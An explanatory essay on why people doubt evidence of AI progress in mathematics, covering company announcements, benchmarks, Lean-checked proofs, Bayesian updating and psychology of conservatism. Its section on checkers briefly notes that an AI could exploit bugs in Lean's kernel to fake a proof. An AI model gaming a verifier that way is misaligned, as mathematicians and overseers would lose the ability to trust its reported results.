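# Why people reject evidence of AI progress, and how skeptics' predictions have turned out

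## AI capability, and the kinds of evidence for it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude models. The next morning, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty" and that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity". About three hours later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They maintain Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and its library, Mathlib.

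Many people think AI systems can do, or will soon do, much less than reports suggest. This view, called capability skepticism, is often sensible, since companies have reasons to exaggerate and some early reports turn out wrong. But it can also stop responding to evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a shell game in which people insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing, name something it has not done yet, and promise to reconsider when it does that. The word "denial" fits only when someone keeps a belief about capability despite evidence of a kind they would accept on another subject. Judging whether that has happened requires knowing which claim the person rejects and how good the evidence for it is.

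### Four claims

Someone who calls AI overrated may be rejecting any of four claims: that an AI system can do a given task when tested, that it understands what it is doing, that it is useful or widely used, and that it is good for people. Only the first claim is about capability, which is the subject here. A person can reject the other three without denying that the system can do the task.

On this reading, little of the association's statement is about AI capability. The association complains that no human being understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, that power over research has passed to a few companies, and that those companies need democratic oversight. Only the sentence about full certainty bears on whether the proof is right. That sentence is true, but very little in any science would pass a test of full certainty, and the association gave no view on how likely the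 proof was to be correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the announcement that he was not 100% sure either, but he bet that the proof would stand.

The title of Aaronson's post uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a joke about the claim that language models understand. The phrase dates from 2021 and implies that the models string words together with no grasp of meaning. Many readers missed the joke and scolded him for using it. A philosopher can believe that the models are parrots in this sense and still accept that they produced a valid proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happened inside the machine.

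Whether people can understand a proof is a separate question, and one that mathematicians care about a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. This is a real failing, and it is evidence about AI's ability to write papers that a specialist can follow, but it is very little evidence about AI's ability to find proofs.

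A result can also demonstrate capability without being useful. In another result from the same release, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, called the result unprecedented if true but said it had no practical value, because it removes randomness from some algorithms whose randomized versions were already fast. Aaronson estimated that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for a single proof in September 2026, and one can think that a poor use of money while agreeing that the proof is correct.

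People can accept that AI is capable and still question whether it is good for people or for mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in computer-checked proof, grant that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". But they object to calls to translate all of mathematics into computer-checked form as fast as possible, which they think would more likely than not do lasting damage if done badly.

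### Evidence, from the easiest to fake to the hardest

Outright fakery is probably rare. Errors that favor whoever made them are more common, and some kinds of evidence are much more prone to them than others.

A company's announcement is the weakest kind of evidence, because the company decides what to publish, when, and how to describe it, and often nobody outside can run the system. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, credits the results to an internal model, and Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that had produced them. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reported rumors among mathematicians about where the proof had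 come from, which OpenAI denied. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published an account of the part he and Alpöge had played, which differed substantially from the company's. Announcements still carry some weight, because a company that publishes a bad proof gets caught. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

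A benchmark score is better evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, and if the model is public, other people can repeat the test. Two problems are common. The questions and answers may have been in the model's training text, in which case a high score partly measures memory. The score also depends heavily on which questions the testers chose. OpenAI's October results cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, or about 9%, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, as Leech and colleagues point out. Different problems and different amounts of computing could explain the gap without any misreporting, but a reader who saw only one figure would get the wrong idea. Unsolved problems have one advantage as test questions, because no answer exists for a model to memorize.

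They have no answer key for the marker either, so somebody has to read the proof. An expert with no stake in the outcome who goes through an argument and finds no mistake is strong evidence, and for most of its history mathematics has had nothing stronger. The weakness is that reading takes time and the new proofs are long. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution runs to 166 pages, and a week after its release Aaronson thought that probably no human had read and understood it. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the computer code, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. (Human authors make the same demands on readers. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Torres notes, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI models reported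 problems in it within hours.)

A computer-checked proof is the hardest kind of evidence to fake. Aaronson observed that, as of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a certificate from Lean, while several results without one had proved faulty. But this kind of evidence exists for mathematics, some parts of computing and hardly anything else. A computer can't verify a legal brief or a diagnosis in the same way. This is a good reason to use mathematics as the main test case in disputes over AI capability, and to be careful about applying conclusions from it to other work.

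### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People use software for the checking because a formal proof must include even the steps that ordinary proofs leave for a trained reader to fill in. In Lean, the writer supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from the axioms or from something already proved. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor says in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that he uses Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, which lets new proofs build on old ones. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems.

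Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. By Hales's count, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

Lean cannot check that a formal statement matches the problem people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless writer can put this into Lean as a statement about all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but it would reject any proof of it, so this mistake does no harm. A mistranslation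 that makes the problem easier is dangerous, because there may then be a valid proof of the formal statement that doesn't solve the intended problem.

This worry is more serious for some problems than for others. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard counted around 38 such cases among the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since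 1960, but the accompanying code proves a corollary from the paper instead. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but readers could easily assume so when told that a paper comes with Lean code.

Buzzard proposed four questions to ask of any such code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through them for the Riemann hypothesis:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one? It was Mathlib's own.
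- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, all 17 million lines.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a lookalike? Two independent tools compared the theorem proved with Mathlib's wording and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Lean's kernel has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof address this risk because each comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

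Lean also doesn't show who did the work. A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but a skeptic may fairly ask how much of the proof came from the machine. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, according to Torres's summary of the press coverage, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The evidence of who did the work is the word of the people involved, so it deserves the weight of an announcement, even when the mathematics is solid.

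### Mathematical results, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: AI systems struggled with grade-school word problems, as Leech and colleagues recall. Testers compared the systems' final answers with an answer key.
- July 2025: Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Human graders marked the written proofs.
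- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.
- 8 September 2026: An OpenAI model solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an external force, showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. It took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). A Lean proof came with the announcement, which left the version without a force open.
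- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems and reported full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% had a complete Lean certificate, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified statement and proof the next day.
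- 4 December 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean checked one such counterexample, which is all a disproof needs.

The checking has mostly grown stricter as the problems have grown harder, which would be surprising if the results were mainly publicity. The response to the December result also shows a specialist matching belief to evidence. OpenAI's six papers reach these spaces, which topologists call exotic spheres, by more than one route, and the Lean proof follows only one of them, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The proof does not cover the further claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. Kim Morrison had helped invent the method behind the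 unchecked route and had good reason to want it to be right. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison greeted the checked route with "Wow!" but wrote of the other that, with no Lean proof yet, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison then set up a public project to find out whether the unchecked route was right.

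## How far a report of success should move a belief

Morrison believed the part of the December result that Lean had checked and stayed undecided about the rest. Bayes's rule, an eighteenth-century theorem of probability, gives a way to work out how far a belief should move in a case like this. It is easiest to use with odds. A 5% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 19: one chance that the claim is true for every nineteen that it is false. When evidence arrives,

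odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

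Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that current AI systems can do research-level mathematics, meaning they can prove new results professional mathematicians would publish. A company then announces that its model has done so. The person thinks the company would certainly announce a real success, and would have a 50% chance of announcing something similar without one. The announcement is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 10%. A week later the company releases a Lean-checked proof. The person judges this 100 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 200:19, a probability of about 91%.

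This multiplication works only if each ratio is conditional on the earlier evidence. If the listener meant 100 as the weight of the announcement and proof together, multiplying by 2 as well counts the announcement twice. The right odds are then 100:19, or a probability of about 84%.

A likelihood ratio of 100 implies that evidence like this would turn up at most one time in a hundred if the machine could not do the work. In general, if the evidence would still appear with probability f when the claim is false, the ratio can't exceed 1/f. For example, if a referee passes 5% of wrong proofs, the referee's approval has a ratio of at most 20.

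Where a person ends up also depends on where they started. The same ratio of 100 raises a belief of 0.1% to only about 9%, and a belief of 50% to 99%. So a person can remain doubtful after a Lean-checked proof without making a mistake, provided they are much less doubtful than before. A belief that starts at exactly zero doesn't move at all, because zero times any ratio is still zero.

### Ten announcements from one company

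If ten announcements each independently doubled the odds a listener gives a claim, together they would multiply those odds by 1,024 and raise the listener's confidence from 5% to 98%. Almost everyone would rightly refuse to move that far on a company's word alone.

The ratio of 2 came from the listener's belief that the company had a 50% chance of being the kind that announces a breakthrough whether or not it has one. If the claim is false, the first announcement shows that the company is of this kind, since a careful company would have kept quiet. But such a company would also make every later announcement, whether or not the claim is true. Each announcement after the first therefore has a ratio of 1, and all ten together have a ratio of 2. The listener should stop at 10% and wait for another kind of evidence.

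*The importance of being conservative*, a paper on how people revise probabilities, proves that someone who treats connected pieces of evidence as separate, or an unreliable source as reliable, will probably end up with odds that are too extreme. It argues that both conditions are very common outside the laboratory.

The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis faced the same problem with software, because running one checker ten times would add nothing. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged runs of several checkers written by different people, including nanoda, which accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A bug in one checker would probably not be in another. A flaw in Lean's underlying logic could still fool them all, which is partly why the Lean developer Joachim Breitner had built one of the two checkers that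 come with proofs of their own correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, but he had not yet seen an AI agent exploit one to fake a proof unless someone had asked it to.

### What failure has to count for

Suppose the listener who sees a 5% chance that current systems can do research-level mathematics waits a year to see whether any company releases a Lean-checked proof of a well-known open problem. They put the chance of this at 50% if the systems can do such mathematics and at 0.5% if they can't. A proof would raise their 5% to 84%, and a year without one would lower it to about 2.6%. They expect a proof with a probability of about 3%, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is 3% × 84% + 97% × 2.6%, or about 5%, which is where they started.

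The average of the confidence levels a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their confidence now. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence. If success would raise a person's confidence, failure has to lower it, and a large rise that seems unlikely is balanced by a small fall that seems likely.

Someone who says a successful proof would have told them nothing about whether AI can do mathematics is saying that success was equally likely either way. Failure was then equally likely either way too, so they can't cite it as evidence for their view. An enthusiast makes the same mistake by counting every solved problem as evidence and dismissing every failure as something the next model will fix.

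After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, a reader commented on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies. The reader called the disproof "yet another verification that LLMs are probabilistic retrievers" and argued that true reasoning machines would have solved all of Erdős's problems. The reader was thus counting both the solved problem and the unsolved ones against LLMs. He or she also asked what the success rate was over all the problems people had tried, which is a very good question, because one success in ten attempts is stronger evidence of ability than one in ten thousand. But a low success rate can only reduce the weight of a success, not make a new proof count as evidence that machines are unable to find new proofs.

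### Why people move too little

People depart from Bayes's rule even when they have nothing at stake. In three experiments reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), participants estimated probabilities as evidence came in. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction but less than Bayes's rule requires, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

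Ward Edwards gave the best-known illustration in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the right answer is about 97%. Edwards found that people typically say something between 70% and 80%. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. Their typical answers fit that estimate. On a logarithmic scale of the odds, where equal evidence makes equal steps, 70% is a quarter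 of the way from 50% to the right answer, and 80% is about two-fifths of the way.

In Phillips and Edwards's experiments, the shortfall in people's updating was the same whatever probability they started from, so it isn't peculiar to skeptics. It stayed constant as evidence accumulated. It shrank when each piece of evidence was weaker, so people fell furthest behind when single observations were most informative. If this carries over from chips to theorems, which nobody has shown, people will underreact most to the strongest evidence, such as a Lean-checked proof. Slow updating alone is therefore poor evidence of denial, because people also update too slowly when judging bags of chips.

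Psychologists disagree about the cause. Edwards considered that people might misjudge how informative each chip is, or might judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly, and he favored the second explanation. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, argued that people may reason well enough but avoid giving numbers close to 0 or 100%. On that account, part of the apparent failure to update is only a reluctance to sound certain, and a bet might show a stronger belief than a stated percentage does. Phillips and Edwards found that participants learned more when they were paid according to their answers.

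Another explanation is that the participants may be reasoning well but not fully trusting the experimenter. Suppose a participant thinks there is a one in four chance that the draw is rigged in a way that makes eight reds as likely from the mostly blue bag as from an honest draw from the mostly red one. The right answer then drops from 97% to about 78%, which is what people typically say.

If participants distrusted the draw as a whole, their distrust should matter more as the chips accumulate, because no number of chips from a rigged draw can settle the question. But Phillips and Edwards found a constant shortfall. Doubt about each chip separately fits their results better, since every chip then loses a fixed share of its weight. To answer 80%, however, a participant would have to believe that more than one chip in four had been reported in the wrong color. Distrust probably explains some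 of the conservatism in the laboratory, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it. It is a much better explanation of how people treat company announcements, because companies do choose which results to announce.

### When two reasonable people move apart

The same piece of news sometimes makes an optimist more optimistic and a skeptic more skeptical. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when this can happen without bias on either side.

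Two people who start with different probabilities but agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, because they multiply their odds by the same number. They can move apart if they also disagree about something else that affects how the evidence bears on the claim. Jern and colleagues used diagrams of causes and effects to identify which situations allow this. They applied the analysis to earlier studies of polarization and ran their own experiment, in which people tended to move in the direction the analysis predicted.

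When a company announces a proof without releasing it, an optimist and a skeptic can both follow the rules of probability and still move in opposite directions. Say the optimist is 60% confident beforehand that the company has a real proof. She thinks companies publicize results as soon as they have them, so she estimates that a company with a real proof would make a bare announcement like this 40% of the time, and a company without one 20% of the time. The ratio of those likelihoods is 2, which raises her confidence to 75%. The skeptic starts at 20%. He thinks a company with a real proof would nearly always attach it, so he expects a bare announcement only 10% of the time from a company that has one and 20% of the time from a company that doesn't. His ratio is one half, which lowers his confidence to 11%.

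The skeptic's assumption has also become more plausible, because a missing formal proof is now more suspicious. It meant little when writing one took years, but Hales describes 2026 as the year in which using AI to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones became practical.

But a skeptic who discounts a report because a real proof would come with a certificate must treat a certificate as strong evidence of a real proof, and revise his belief substantially when one appears. Skeptics faced both situations in quick succession with the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. OpenAI first described the result on a call with reporters, and The Next Web noted that it had not published the proof. Tristan Buckmaster said he hadn't seen it. OpenAI then released a paper and a Lean version, which it said had taken its models a further 17 hours to write and verify. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its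 Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that nobody now had to take the company's word for the mathematics. A skeptic could reasonably discount the bare announcement, but one who then gave the certificate no weight either could no longer use this defense and would need some further assumption to protect the belief.

### The record of false alarms

How much to discount a report depends on how often such reports have been wrong, and in what way.

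The best-known mistaken report of success came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website for these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder. "Open" on his site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

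The solutions in those papers were correct. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so a Lean certificate would not have caught the mistake. A specialist exposed it because he knew what "open" meant on his own website.

Anyone who had raised their estimate of AI's ability to prove theorems because of Weil's post should have returned to their earlier estimate, but had little reason to go lower. They should also have raised their estimate of AI's ability to search the literature, which was the real achievement. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was also literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions. A reader who had concluded from the October episode that AI only looks things up would have missed this change.

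The false alarm of August 2026 was different, because the company had described its result accurately and the exaggeration came later, as the news spread. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The claim that AI had proved the hypothesis itself became common enough that Scientific American ran a correction, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the magazine that even a very optimistic person would see no path from these methods to the full hypothesis. He also praised Anthropic's post as "remarkably restrained".

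A correction like this can mislead in the other direction. Someone who read only the headline would have learned that an AI had failed to do something. But the article quotes Maynard saying that the model seemed to have supplied a "real new idea". It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later logged the checks on Alpöge's proof, calling the result further evidence that AI can do interesting research. Those comments should have raised a skeptic's estimate of what AI can do. Maynard's remark about one set of methods also didn't imply that machines couldn't prove the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it about three months later.

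Some of the mathematics in the October 2026 release was wrong. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew shared a sign error, and none came with Lean code, according to Xena. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. That makes 17 of 722 papers, or about 2.4%. The count covers only the first four days, so the true figure is almost certainly higher, but it would have to be many times higher to cast doubt on the release as a whole.

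The undisclosed prompts matter a great deal to a claim about what the model can do alone, though not to whether a proof is right, because a prompt can give just the problem or also supply the key idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. It also said that one of the most striking results, on the zeros of the zeta function, had not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result used far more computing than the rest. A reader who assumed that every result took as little computing as the typical one would therefore have overrated the model.

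Mathematicians had already complained about this way of releasing results. In June 2026 a working group of sixteen published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration objects to companies publicizing results "on market timelines", through press releases and blog posts, before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. It also warns policymakers that the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, and advises them to consult experts. UC San Diego Today, the university's news site, added that pressure to outpace competitors pushes companies to claim breakthroughs too early.

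This is a good argument for a low ratio on announcements. A company that gains from a claim whether or not it is true is more likely to make it falsely. The argument is much weaker when the evidence doesn't depend on the company's honesty. A commercial incentive can't make Lean accept an invalid step, and the declaration lists formal verification among the safeguards that mathematicians should demand where appropriate. But it also warns about mistranslated formal statements and press coverage that understates earlier mathematicians' contributions.

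The declaration also calls for results to keep going through peer review, which it says blog posts can't replace. Review can still establish whether a result is new, who deserves credit and what the ideas are. But once several independent programs have checked every step of a proof, review adds much less confidence that the theorem is true.

Another complaint in the declaration is that companies use particular mathematical tasks as a misleading measure of how well their products reason in general, and it deserves more attention from optimists. A result with a ratio of 100 for the claim that AI can prove theorems may have a ratio of 2 or less for the claim that it can run a legal department. How far the result should move the second belief depends on how closely the two abilities go together, which a certificate does not show.

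### How large the discount should be

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI news, so the figures below are rough judgments based on the record so far and on what could go wrong with each kind of evidence. The claim is still that current systems can do research-level mathematics, and each row starts again from a probability of 5%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Another announcement from a company whose earlier ones nobody has checked | about 1 | 5% |
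| A first announcement, without a proof | 2 | 10% |
| A benchmark score on questions the company chose | 3 | 14% |
| Success on new problems that outsiders chose, with experts marking | 10 | 34% |
| A new proof that independent experts have read and accepted | 20 | 51% |
| A Lean-checked proof whose formal statement nobody has vetted | 30 | 61% |
| A Lean-checked proof with a vetted statement | 100 | 84% |

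The announcement figure suits the autumn of 2025, just after the Erdős episode. By December 2026 it was probably too low for mathematics, because most of the past year's major announcements had turned out to be correct. A ratio of 5 would be easy to defend for mathematical claims from a company with that record, but not for its claims about medicine or office work, where mistakes take longer to discover.

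Success on problems that outsiders choose deserves more weight because the company can't pick the ones its model is good at. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions from leading specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish without expert review whether such answers are correct. The marking therefore matters as much as the choice of problems.

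The last two rows of the table differ because the code might prove something easier than the intended theorem. The difference is smaller than one might expect, for a reason Kevin Buzzard gave in the Xena post. He argued that the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that its code proves the statement. A mistake in the definitions would most likely make the statement impossible to prove, as with the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

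For the claim that a machine can do such work, a vetted certificate gets a ratio of only 100 because some doubt remains about how much of the work people did. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they were judging whether the theorem had been proved, and that claim needs a far higher ratio. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. If one such claim in a thousand were right, a ratio of 100 would raise the probability of a given claim to only 9%, and reaching 99% would take a ratio of about 100,000. A vetted statement and several independent checkers can plausibly supply that. The checks also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with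 them.

These figures also show how much doubt discounting can excuse. Someone at 5% in April 2026 might count only three later results: the unit distance disproof, which outside mathematicians verified, and the Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results, each with a Lean proof. This leaves out the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. With a ratio of 20 for the first result and the cautious figure of 30 for each of the others, the combined ratio is 18,000, which takes the person above 99%. Even if they moved as sluggishly as Edwards's participants did with the chips, they would have reached between 38% and 74%.

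Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three results don't share a single flaw, but people might have secretly done the real work each time. To stay at 5% for that reason, a person would have to think it about as likely that mathematicians had settled three famous problems and let a machine get the credit as that the machine had settled them.

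## What people see of AI, and how old it is

The calculation that took a doubter from 5% to above 99% assumed that the person had heard about three results and knew who had checked them. Many people haven't heard about them, and judge AI by what a chatbot did the last time they tried one and by a few screenshots of other people's attempts. They can reason honestly from this evidence and still end up with a view that is a year or two out of date.

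### Light use and old impressions

Most Americans now use AI, but usually not much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, described their experience of it as "broad, but not deep". Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Frequent use at work is less common. Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology companies but between 8% and 17% in most industries.

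Very few people use AI as much as its developers do. In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that about 6% used it every day for both work and personal life. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the hours worked there by interactive AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday and an engineer who supervises several agents all day both count as AI users, but they have seen AI do very different things.

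They have probably also used different models. AI companies tend to keep their strongest models for paying customers, and most people don't pay. Even paying customers couldn't have tried the internal OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Suppose someone asked a chatbot to summarize a report in early 2025, found an invented quotation in the summary and decided the tool was useless. The company replaced the model within months, but this person had stopped using the chatbot and never saw the new one. Someone who had overrated the same chatbot would have kept using it and run into its mistakes. So experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. Organizational researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

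Using AI regularly does not fully correct people's misjudgments of it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people both overestimate and underestimate AI, and that feedback does not reliably correct either error. It cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to an algorithm's forecasts after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

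People who follow the news can be out of date too. In December 2025 the *Fortune* reporter Sharon Goldman covered a new paper, with more than 50 co-authors, on whether language models can make scientific discoveries. "The answer is no", she wrote, although the models had shown promise on parts of the process. The unit distance disproof followed five months later. A reader who remembered the paper's conclusion but not its date would then have had a respectable source for a belief that was no longer true.

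### Uneven ability

AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find very hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of miscounting the letters in a common word and getting a riddle wrong when it is rephrased. Language models miscount letters because they receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so the spelling of a word is not directly part of their input. The mistake has very little to do with whether a model can find a proof.

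Abilities are much more closely correlated in people than in AI systems. Someone who can't add fractions almost certainly can't do calculus, so failing an easy task is strong evidence about a person's other abilities. If a good mathematician would fail some simple puzzle 1% of the time, and a person with no mathematical ability 50% of the time, one failure should lower an observer's confidence that they are watching a mathematician from 50% to about 2%. If an AI system capable of research-level mathematics would fail the same puzzle 20% of the time, and an incapable one 40%, one failure should lower the observer's confidence that the system is capable from 50% to only 33%. An observer who applies the human figures to the AI system will lower their confidence far too much.

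In laboratory experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that participants expected tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI too, which distorted their expectations in predictable ways. The paper also reports a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost significantly more trust in the AI when its unhelpful answers looked less like what a person might have said, even though these answers were no less helpful than its other unhelpful ones.

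Projection can also make people overconfident in AI. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't, and tended to overrate the AI relative to themselves. People reason this way when they hear that an AI proved a theorem and assume it can be trusted with a company's accounts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalize from a model's right and wrong answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models would succeed.

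The most direct test of whether people judge an AI more harshly for failing at easy tasks mostly found that they don't. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But people bid 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, a difference that could easily be chance.

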